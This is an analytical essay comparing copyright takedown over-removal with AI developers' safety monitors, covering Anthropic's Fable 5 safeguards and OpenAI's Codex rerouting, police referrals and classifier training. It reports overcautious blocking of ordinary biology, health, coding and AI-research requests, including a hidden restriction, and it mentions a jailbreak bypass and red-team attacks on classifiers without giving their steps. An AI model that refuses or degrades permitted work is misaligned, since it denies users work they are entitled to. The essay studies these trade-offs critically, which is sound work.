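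The formula also assumes that everyone who won a dispute was in the right. This is doubtful, since uploaders can win without anyone judging the claim. If a third of the winners had infringed, the 17% would fall to about 12%.

The estimate also assumes that every wronged user who disputes goes on to win, which probably makes it too low. Uploaders lost about a third of their disputes in 2025, but those who appealed against the rejection won 75% of the time. Some of those who did not appeal would presumably have won too. If only half of the wronged users who disputed won, the estimated error rate would double.

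These corrections affect the estimate less than the share of people who dispute a removal does. Changing that share from one in ten to one in fifty multiplies the estimate by five, and the true share could be well outside that range.

A random sample avoids the problem, because it does not depend on who complains. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples material it has removed from Facebook and Instagram and has people judge whether each item broke the rules. At the end of the first half of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so about 8% or 9% were mistakes.

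Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, reversed 55% of the Facebook removals it examined. Both figures could be right because they cover different cases. Meta's figure covers most of its removals, including obvious spam that nobody would bother to defend. The Centre reviews only cases that a user cared enough to take to an outside body and for which Meta supplied the material. Meta's own labellers also decide what counts as a mistake in its sample, and outside reviewers might find more.

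People appeal because something happened to them, so appeals against removals and bans can at best help estimate a monitor's precision, not how much harm it missed. Complaints to Appeals Centre Europe about harmful posts that platforms had left up are a rare exception, because someone other than the poster had a reason to complain.

### What happens when nobody answers

Reversal rates also depend on who has to act. When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the decision first goes to the company that made the claim, which loses if it does not reply in time. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, covering the second half of 2023, explains that uploaders won over 65% of disputes because claimants released the claim or did not respond in time. A claimant might do either because its claim was wrong or because the video earned too little to make the dispute worth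 contesting.

YouTube has suggested that the high success rate shows that its dispute process works. EFF doubts this, because so many creators are afraid to use it. The success rate helps only the people who dispute. It is also weak evidence about the merits of the claims, which almost never reach a court. If both sides persist, YouTube restores the video and the claimant has to sue. Only 10,698 of the 2.5 billion claims in 2025 got that far, and fewer than 1% of those, about a hundred at most, led to a lawsuit.

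Appeals Centre Europe also rules for the user when a platform does not supply the material, but its decisions are not binding, so a user can win by default and still have no account. Most of these default decisions are in suspension cases. Users sent the Centre more than 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes said they could not find it, or sent only the user's profile description. The missing content also makes the 35% reversal rate for suspensions hard to interpret. If platforms found it easier to supply the post when the violation was clear, the suspensions the Centre saw would have been unusually well justified.

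An Anthropic ban, by contrast, stands until the company lifts it, so an unanswered appeal leaves the user banned. The company also reviews its own decision. This arrangement alone could produce a much lower reversal rate than Content ID's, even if both systems were wrong equally often. If Anthropic had to restore any account whose appeal went unanswered for a month, its reversal rate would depend heavily on how quickly its staff worked.

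The two systems have similar overturn rates when measured against all decisions instead of only the contested ones. Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026, and uploaders overturned 0.35% of Content ID claims in 2025. The two aren't necessarily equally accurate, because the formula needs a different guess for each. A wrongly banned customer has more reason to appeal, because they lose much more than an uploader whose video keeps playing. But the customer also has to persuade the company that issued the ban, while an uploader may win because the claimant doesn't reply.

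If one wrongly banned user in ten appealed and Anthropic's reviewers recognised every mistake, about 420,000 of the accounts banned in the first half of 2026, or 3.7%, were banned wrongly. If the reviewers recognised only half of the mistakes at the same appeal rate, the number would be 840,000. If nearly every wrongly banned user appealed and the reviewers were accurate, it would be close to the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned.

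The trend is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Anthropic's reversal rate was about 4% in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, February 2025) and about 3% in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), and it was still about 3% at the end of that year. Then bans rose nearly eightfold and the reversal rate more than tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed barely changed. The new bans may have included more mistakes, or reviewers may have become more careful or more generous, which would have raised the reversal rate even if the bans were just as accurate as before.

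## Why do takedown rules reward removing too much?

Under US copyright law, a platform risks very little by removing a lawful video but may have to pay a great deal for leaving an infringing one up. This helps explain why most platforms remove material when in doubt. A Supreme Court ruling in March 2026 made it less risky for some services to refuse a bad takedown notice, but it gave no new rights to users whose lawful material is removed.

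### What each mistake costs

A copyright owner who wins in court can claim statutory damages without proving any financial loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, with a maximum of $150,000 only for wilful infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Because the total grows with the number of works, a site full of users' uploads could easily owe more than it is worth.

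Someone who sends a false takedown notice risks much smaller damages. The victim can recover only provable losses and legal costs, and has to show that the sender knew the claim was false. Few people could put a figure on what they lost when a home video was taken down for two weeks. The services that Urban and colleagues interviewed mostly thought such lawsuits were too slow and expensive to be worthwhile. Users could in theory sue the platform, but they would struggle to win, and platforms routinely limit this liability in their terms of service.

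| Mistake | Who can sue | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Platform leaves infringing material up | Copyright owner | Up to $150,000 per work, with no proof of loss |
| Sender makes a false claim | User or platform | Proven losses and legal costs, if the sender knew the claim was false |
| Platform removes lawful material | User | Usually little or nothing |

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a platform's staff are 99% sure that a video is lawful, and that if they are wrong, there is a 2% chance the owner will sue and win $150,000. Leaving the video up then has an expected cost of $30 (1% × 2% × $150,000). If removing a lawful video costs the platform $5 in lost goodwill, the expected cost of removal is just under $5. The staff would have to be about 99.8% sure the video was lawful before refusing the notice made financial sense.

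The same numbers show why many platforms hardly check the videos they are asked to remove. Paying a lawyer to check one costs $50, while removing a lawful video loses the platform at most $5.

Some services check the notices they receive, and they described doing so as a gamble. One sent the hardest notices it received to a regular meeting of senior staff, who decided whether to "bet the company" by refusing to remove material that a sender had wrongly targeted. Another said up to fifteen people might examine a difficult request. A service with a small team sometimes asked senders to withdraw notices against material that looked like fair use, but removed the material if they refused.

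### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

A jury awarded $1 billion to Sony and other music companies that had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. Cox couldn't use the statute's protection because it had no reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and the jury found it liable for its customers' infringement.

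The Supreme Court threw out that verdict on 25 March 2026, with all nine justices agreeing that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is responsible for its users' infringement under this doctrine only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Lower courts had also held companies liable if they knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Under the new test, continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough to make a company liable.

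Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new test far too narrow. She argued that internet providers would now have little reason to follow the takedown statute, and that the majority had consigned its protection "to obsolescence", as quoted in Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026). The majority replied that the statute offered only a defence and did not create liability.

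The ruling is clearest for companies that only carry data. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, broadly welcome it but think it leaves hosts such as YouTube in an uncertain position. A host that ignored a notice about a specific file used to face liability, but it can now argue that it knew about the file and never intended the infringement. Within two days of the ruling, X, formerly Twitter, cited the new test against a group of music publishers in a *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference* (2026).

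Copyright owners have other arguments. In another case against Twitter, a court accepted at an early stage that ignoring takedown notices could make the platform a direct infringer, which avoids the *Cox* test. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), argues that this reasoning shouldn't work, but a cautious company lawyer aware of the case would probably keep removing content. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expected no "material shift" in online enforcement.

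If fear of damages drives over-removal, hosts should gradually become more willing to refuse doubtful notices, at least if courts read *Cox* broadly. Whether they do would be a useful test of the theory. However, removing lawful material still has as few consequences for a host as before, so a host that doesn't care about its users has no new reason to check notices.

### Everyone leaves the checking to someone else

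Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, trace over-removal through three stages: senders file too many takedown notices, platforms comply with too many of them, and users assert their rights too rarely.

Agents who send notices for copyright owners want to send as many as possible as cheaply as possible, and the law gives them little reason to send fewer. A user who claims that a removal was a mistake does so under penalty of perjury, but a sender faces that penalty only for the claim to be acting for the owner. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it accepted a sincere belief as enough, even if mistaken. One service told Urban and colleagues that a well-known "copyright troll" (someone who makes money from copyright threats) had sent it huge numbers of "trash"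 notices, apparently to make it impossible to respond properly.

Platforms could catch the bad notices, but checking them takes staff time and often leaves the platform unsure. Fiala and Husovec cite a study of parodies by Erickson and Kretschmer, who found that takedown rates followed what copyright owners wanted and did not change when the parodies' legal status did. One would expect this result if platforms seldom check whether the material is lawful.

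Users are the last check on mistaken takedowns, but most don't contest removals, for the reasons given in the previous section. Even so, the notice senders in Urban and colleagues' study described counter-notices as a meaningful safeguard against their own mistakes. The platforms were uncomfortable judging claims. Each group had some reason to think checking was someone else's job, which left it to users.

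### Crying wolf

Over-reporting can also defeat its own purpose, as the economist Előd Takáts shows for banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). US banks must report transactions they find suspicious, and the government fines them if they fail to report money laundering. It does not fine them for reporting honest customers, as happened to the former presidential candidate Bob Dole.

In Takáts's model, a bank checks a transfer, gets an imperfect indication of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to file a report. The bank can't say in a report how suspicious it was, so the government decides how hard to investigate knowing only that the bank filed one. If investigators later uncover laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine.

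Even a transfer that looks clean might be laundering. The bank will therefore report clean-looking transfers too once the fine exceeds a certain level:

maximum useful fine = cost of filing a report / (chance that a clean-looking transfer is laundering × chance that investigators uncover it)

Suppose that 1 transfer in 1,000 is laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. A transfer that passes the check then has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being laundering. If investigators would uncover one in ten such cases, the bank's chance of a fine is 1 in 90,000. When a report costs $50 to file, any fine above $4.5 million makes it cheaper to report every single transfer. (These numbers are invented, but Takáts lists real fines of $24 million to $50 million for failures to report.)

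Once the bank reports everything, its reports contain no information, so they don't help investigators find launderers, and the bank has wasted money on checking and filing. Takáts concludes that society would be better off with no fines than with excessive ones. Moderate fines are better than either, because a bank that faces no fine doesn't check its transfers.

A moderate fine can work only if filing a report is expensive enough compared with checking a transfer. Otherwise, any fine large enough to make the bank check will also make it report everything. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate serious crimes harder anyway. The bank is then already more likely to get caught, and a larger fine could push it into reporting everything.

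American figures on money-laundering reports fit this explanation reasonably well. The agency that collects the reports imposed $0.1 million in fines for reporting failures in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' reports rose steeply from 1996 to 2004, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. Regulators complained of "defensive filing". Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

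Evidence from Italy is more encouraging about enforcement. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used data from before and after inspections to estimate their effect on banks' reports. Inspections led banks to file more, particularly when the authority followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also predicts that some pressure improves reporting, and it suggests that Italian banks had not reached the point where more pressure only adds low-quality reports.

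Copyright notices, like bank reports, take little effort to send and carry little risk for the sender if they are wrong. Google received 4,275 notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012. Several services blamed the increase on Google's online form, which made sending easier, and some refused to introduce their own for fear of a flood of notices. Requiring senders to write an email instead served, in effect, the same purpose as Takáts's reporting fee. However, Urban and colleagues found no clear evidence that forms cause floods, and services that had adopted forms said the average complaint improved.

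Unlike a bad bank report, which mostly wastes an investigator's time, a bad takedown notice often removes somebody's work before anyone has investigated.

### Deadlines

Short deadlines leave platforms even less time to check requests. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. It also requires platforms to set up a removal process, as IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026) notes. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request, and they must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

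Within those two days, a platform has to decide whether the person complaining is the person in the picture and whether that person agreed to its publication. Often it can't establish either. The law sets a short deadline to protect real victims, since an image can spread widely in an afternoon. But the deadline also helps someone who impersonates an adult performer to get the performer's own pictures taken down.

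The EU gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content once a national authority orders them to, and Fiala and Husovec put the maximum penalty at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The platform does not have to guess whether the material is illegal, and the user can challenge the order in court. A platform under the 48-hour rule has more time but must judge a private person's claim by itself, so it may well make more mistakes. Still, platforms that fear one-hour orders might remove borderline posts before any authority asks.

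It is unclear how much lawful material platforms remove because of these deadlines. Germany used to threaten platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove some kinds of hate speech within 24 hours. Even there, Fiala and Husovec found only anecdotal evidence of over-removal. Most of the systematic research is about copyright.

### When removal hurts the business

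Platforms consider more than liability when deciding whether to remove content. In the EU, the "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a search engine to drop results about them that are inaccurate, inadequate or irrelevant. Google disputes many of these requests, sometimes in court. Fiala and Husovec suggest that this is because people want accurate and complete search results, so each removal makes the product slightly worse. The affected websites, such as those of news organisations, also help Google dispute requests by supplying facts it would not otherwise have.

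However, Google's search engine has also complied with nearly all the copyright requests it received, even though completeness matters there too. One likely explanation is that few searchers miss a link to a pirated film, while many would notice if a politician's old scandal disappeared from the results. Another is that copyright owners can threaten enormous statutory damages. Both probably contribute, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

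Goodwill has a similar effect on sites that depend on loyal communities. In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 takedown requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. With so few requests, a site has plenty of time to read each one. Some services also said they wanted to protect their users' freedom of expression, even though the law gave them little incentive to do so.

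Some copyright owners told Urban and colleagues that they review fan sites more carefully than piracy sites because they don't want to alienate their fans. In one case, a platform pointed out that an owner's agent had been targeting fans' work, and the owner's headquarters promptly withdrew the notice. Most users don't have this protection, because no company would notice losing their business.

### The people harmed by misses

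Platforms should still face some penalty for missing illegal material. Some people would make them strictly liable, so that a platform paid for the illegal material it hosted even if it had taken care and didn't know the material was there. The best reason for this is that people harmed by what platforms miss are often as helpless as users whose lawful posts are removed.

The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she "must spend countless hours" trying to get illegal copies of her music taken down, mostly without success. Large companies have software for finding copies, which individual musicians generally lack. Pirate sites copy files across several domains and change the links automatically, so a removed file soon reappears. Someone whose former partner has posted intimate pictures may not know which sites to search. The people harmed by a terrorist recruitment video may never learn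 that it existed.

A notice system makes these victims search for copies themselves. Strict liability would shift that work to the platform, which can scan every upload and earns money from the traffic. In Takáts's model, a bank that faces no fine stops looking for launderers, which supports part of the argument for strict liability. But his reporting fee would burden someone like Schneider, who would have to pay each time another copy appeared.

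But strict liability on its own would make over-removal worse. In the earlier example, staff had to be 99.8% sure that a video was lawful before keeping it up. Doubling the expected damages would raise that to 99.9%, and the platform would still lose only $5 by removing a lawful one.

The helplessness of victims is a good argument for penalizing platforms heavily when they miss material they should remove, but it does not justify light penalties for wrongful removals. Urban and colleagues wrote that liability running in only one direction "produces mistakes and over-enforcement". They proposed penalties for reckless false notices, modest statutory damages for the people such notices harm, and immediate restoration when a user sends a valid counter-notice. They also wanted courts to have more freedom to reduce platforms' damages. Fiala and Husovec tested a different remedy in the laboratory,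 an outside dispute body with fees designed to discourage over-removal, and found that it made decisions more accurate. A platform that had to pay for both kinds of mistake would have a reason to read notices carefully, although a small platform might decide that hosting users' uploads was too risky.

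## Do AI developers face the same pressures as platforms?

AI developers face largely the same pressures as platforms. A developer whose monitor misses something dangerous can face lawsuits, a government order and bad publicity, while a wrongly blocked question usually annoys one person, who tells nobody. But a developer also loses something by over-flagging, because it makes the product it sells worse, and some of the harms its monitor might miss are far worse than a pirated film. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced these pressures in 2026.

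### A cautious launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public release of a kind of model it had previously restricted to selected partners. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it was now blocking almost all of biology because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with risky research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use that virus to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous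 virus.

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and later explained that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is a decent argument, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Fable 5 had stayed unreleased, and almost everyone else got a better model. But it doesn't settle whether a narrower filter would have been safe enough in June.

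Complaints began within hours. The loudest were about a restriction on AI research that Anthropic had hidden from users, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the case that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and was excited about the model, found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

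Ball's complaint points to a motive for over-flagging that platforms seldom have. In takedown systems, the senders of notices, not the platforms, sometimes use false claims against competitors. An AI developer runs its own monitor, and blocking distillation or AI research may also hold back its rivals. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but it is a reason to be more sceptical of a safety margin around AI research than of one around virology.

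### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

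Anthropic then tested how much the bypass had exposed. Many weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

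Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor. But it said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic was right, programmers now face more interruptions so that Fable 5 withholds help that an attacker could get from several other models.

A platform that receives a doubtful takedown notice is in a similar position. An outsider reports a specific failure, and the company thinks the report is weak but acts anyway because the consequences of refusing could be too severe. In Anthropic's case, its newest product was unavailable worldwide for nearly three weeks. A government is unlikely to take a model off the market for refusing too many ordinary questions, such as those about blood pressure.

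After the relaunch, Anthropic set out what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block. It lists debugging and fixing already identified flaws as benign uses, and attributes any blocks on these uses to the safety margin. For the same reason, it blocks "a large fraction" of a riskier but still fairly safe category, which includes testing cryptographic protocols for research.

The August retraining, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, is a more encouraging sign about the company's incentives. No court or regulator required it. Anthropic made the change within two months of launch because it wanted people to be able to use the model for health and education. Twenty years of complaints about the DMCA have not brought a comparable improvement for people whose lawful uploads are removed.

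Cybersecurity has improved less, or at least started from a worse position. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also covers Fable 5.1, which was released at the start of September. It reports that false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development as of September 2026, which leaves cybersecurity with the highest. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks in those three categories, even when Claude has not begun to answer. A customer can therefore pay for a harmless biology question and get no answer from the model they chose.

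### How much traffic did the safeguards affect?

The published figures for Fable 5 range from 0.03% to nearly half. They don't contradict each other, because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, in Anthropic's early data |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by the restriction on AI research alone, as Anthropic estimated at launch |
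| 243 of 500, or about 49% | Health questions that fell back in the June test by Adiniaev and colleagues |

A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that the classifiers flagged was probably well below 5%. Suppose that every session has 20 requests and that one request is flagged in 5% of sessions. Then the classifiers flag only 0.25% of requests. However, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. If the flag comes at a random point in the session and nobody switches back, the weaker model answers about 2.6% of all requests, ten times the share that the classifiers flagged. (The session length is invented, since Anthropic has not published one.)

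None of these figures is a false positive rate. The 5% includes sessions in which someone was trying to write malware. It is also an average over all the model's users, most of whom presumably never asked about viruses or software exploits. A virologist might see several fallbacks in a morning, while a novelist might go months without one.

This concentration is another difference from copyright takedowns, where mistakes affect scattered people who rarely know each other. Biologists and security researchers have employers, conferences and large social media followings, and developers want their business. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up programmes that give some of these professionals wider access. The people who asked harmless questions about cancer symptoms are as scattered as YouTube's uploaders, and most of them probably just read the weaker model's answer.

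### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had made a similar choice four months earlier, when it launched its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards it reserves for models with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said in its safety report on the model that it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule this out.

OpenAI also warned that its monitors might affect legitimate developers while it calibrated them. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The request is worded the same way whether the user wants to fix them or break in. Copyright filters have the same difficulty with parody.

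When a monitor detected suspicious activity, OpenAI's system sent the request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags could lead the system to reroute everything the account sent. Vaughan also cites dozens of user reports of false positives, which nobody independent checked. But at least some of the flags in February were mistakes, because a bug caused OpenAI's system to wrongly flag users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed the bug since.

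Some users might never have noticed the change. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying customer described how Codex suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. Unlike an uploader whose video disappears, somebody who gets a slightly worse answer may not realize that anything has happened. They may conclude that the model isn't very good and not complain, so a count of complaints would miss them.

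OpenAI later changed what happens to flagged requests. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes an extra automated check that delays the answer, and users who don't want to wait can choose a weaker model. Many flags in a short time can still trigger these checks on every request from the account, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The company stresses that a notice does not mean it has found a violation.

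In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool for exporting customers' account records from the developer's own service. About a day later, the developer received a cyber-abuse warning. The developer appealed and lost, without learning which request had caused the warning or which rule it broke. This is only the developer's account, and OpenAI may have seen something that the post leaves out.

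A takedown notice has to identify the material and the work it supposedly copies. An AI developer has a reason to reveal less about why it flagged a request, because attackers test many versions of a request and a precise explanation would speed up their search. Pirates evade filters too, but a pirate who succeeds gets one more copy of a film online, while someone who finds a general way past an AI classifier could use it for many different attacks. This secrecy also makes it harder for an honest developer whose request was flagged to show that the flag was wrong.

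### Telling the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's monitor had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned the user after human reviewers read the conversations. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, as the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

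OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not made a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

The monitor had already flagged the first account, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision about it. If there was a failure, it was in what people decided to do about a correct flag. Banning the user was also a weak response, because the attacker used ChatGPT through another account.

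OpenAI had started to loosen its referral criteria some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will contact the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today, and promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, states that trained staff review flagged conversations and that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

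The decision to refer an account looks easy after its owner has killed eight people. The effect on everyone else depends on how many harmless users also meet the looser criteria, and OpenAI has not published an estimate. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, doubts that current models can reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from a dangerous one. In *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, he gives the example of a novelist working out a murder plot, whom a low threshold could wrongly flag.

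Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and victims' families have also sued. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported the province's attorney general's complaint that OpenAI would not give the province the attacker's conversations.

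Reporting users to the police has also brought criticism. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes many users' fury over the loss of privacy after OpenAI disclosed that it reviewed conversations for threats and might pass them to the police. But a company can tolerate general anger about a policy much more easily than a lawsuit over particular deaths.

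OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million people, so either human reviewers must be dismissing many flags or the classifiers must flag very little. OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to charges, so readers can't tell from the total whether the new criteria increased referrals or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

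The known cases ended very differently. A financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT about a plan to kill a former girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). A farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody over conversations about killing his son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

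Anthropic also refers users to the police. In August it reported a San Francisco man whose conversations seemed to threaten its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man told a newspaper he had been joking, and the police did not detain or charge him. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), another Anthropic report led to the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. These cases are a poor guide to how accurate referrals are in general, because arrests make the news and most mistaken referrals probably don't.

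OpenAI also announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would soon give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Users OpenAI believes are under 18 will get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to including the number of mistaken referrals.

### Which lessons carry over

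A company that suffers much more from misses than from false alarms will block too much. This is the main lesson of takedown law, and it applies to AI developers too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their rules after a public failure, and the tighter rules also affected people who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards voluntarily, so there is also some pressure to block less. But the August retraining came two months after the launch, while the new cybersecurity classifier was ready in under three weeks, and the model stayed offline until then.

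Proposals to punish the senders of false takedown notices are of little use here, because ordinary AI monitoring has no senders. The developer writes the rules, trains the classifier and decides what a flag does, so it is easier to say who is responsible for a mistake, and one retraining can correct thousands at once. Improving YouTube's software could not have fixed the notices that Ella Miller and others sent to Google.

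Police referrals are an exception because the developer is the one sending reports. This puts OpenAI in much the same position as the banks in Takáts's model of "crying wolf". If it is penalized heavily for failing to report a killer but not for reporting a novelist, it will be tempted to report both, and the police will learn less from each report. Two hundred referrals a quarter is far too few to have that effect. The banks in the model could only report or stay silent, but a developer can also send the conversation itself, which lets the police judge how serious the threat is, provided they receive both sides.

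Competition should restrain over-flagging by AI developers more than by platforms, because customers who keep getting refusals can cancel. Anthropic quickly reversed its hidden restriction, which suggests that this pressure is real, although the people who complained were unusually prominent. The pressure is weaker when rival companies block the same requests. It is also weaker when the restricted model is much better than the alternatives, since a programmer may well tolerate a few false alarms a day to use the best model.

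The largest difference is how much harm a miss could do. Congress set copyright damages high and could lower them, but changing the law would not make a biological attack any less deadly. If a wrongful block costs $5, as in the earlier copyright example, then a possible $150,000 award makes blocking worthwhile when the chance of having to pay exceeds 1 in 30,000. For a possible attack that would do $100 billion of damage, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of the attack exceeds 1 in 20 billion.

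That is a good reason to accept many more false positives in virology than in copyright, and it means that a wide safety margin isn't necessarily over-flagging. But at odds of 1 in 20 billion, the argument could justify blocking almost any question about biology. The calculation should use the chance that the block prevents an attack, which is close to zero if a textbook or another company's model gives the same answer. The $5 figure is also far too low for a scientist trying to develop a vaccine. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked that research would have deprived patients of a useful medicine.

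## How often do classifiers block harmless requests to AI models?

How often a classifier blocks harmless requests depends on the kind of request. On ordinary traffic, a good classifier blocks very few. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the version it described in January 2026 refused about 1 request in 2,000. But an earlier version blocked more than a quarter of a set of hard chemistry questions, and some models refuse most harmless requests for help designing proteins.

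### How a production classifier works

Anthropic trains these classifiers largely on text written by its own models. For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution that listed allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. A model without the usual safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise disguised forbidden requests. They then added harmless text from contractors and used all of this text to train language models to tell allowed and forbidden content apart.

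The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier rescored how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Training the classifiers on harmless examples written from the list of allowed content made them over 40% more robust to jailbreaks. This helped because the researchers set the threshold so that the system rarely flagged harmless requests. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can meet that limit with a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

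### From 44% to 0.05%

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product, but it was very hard to break. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions.

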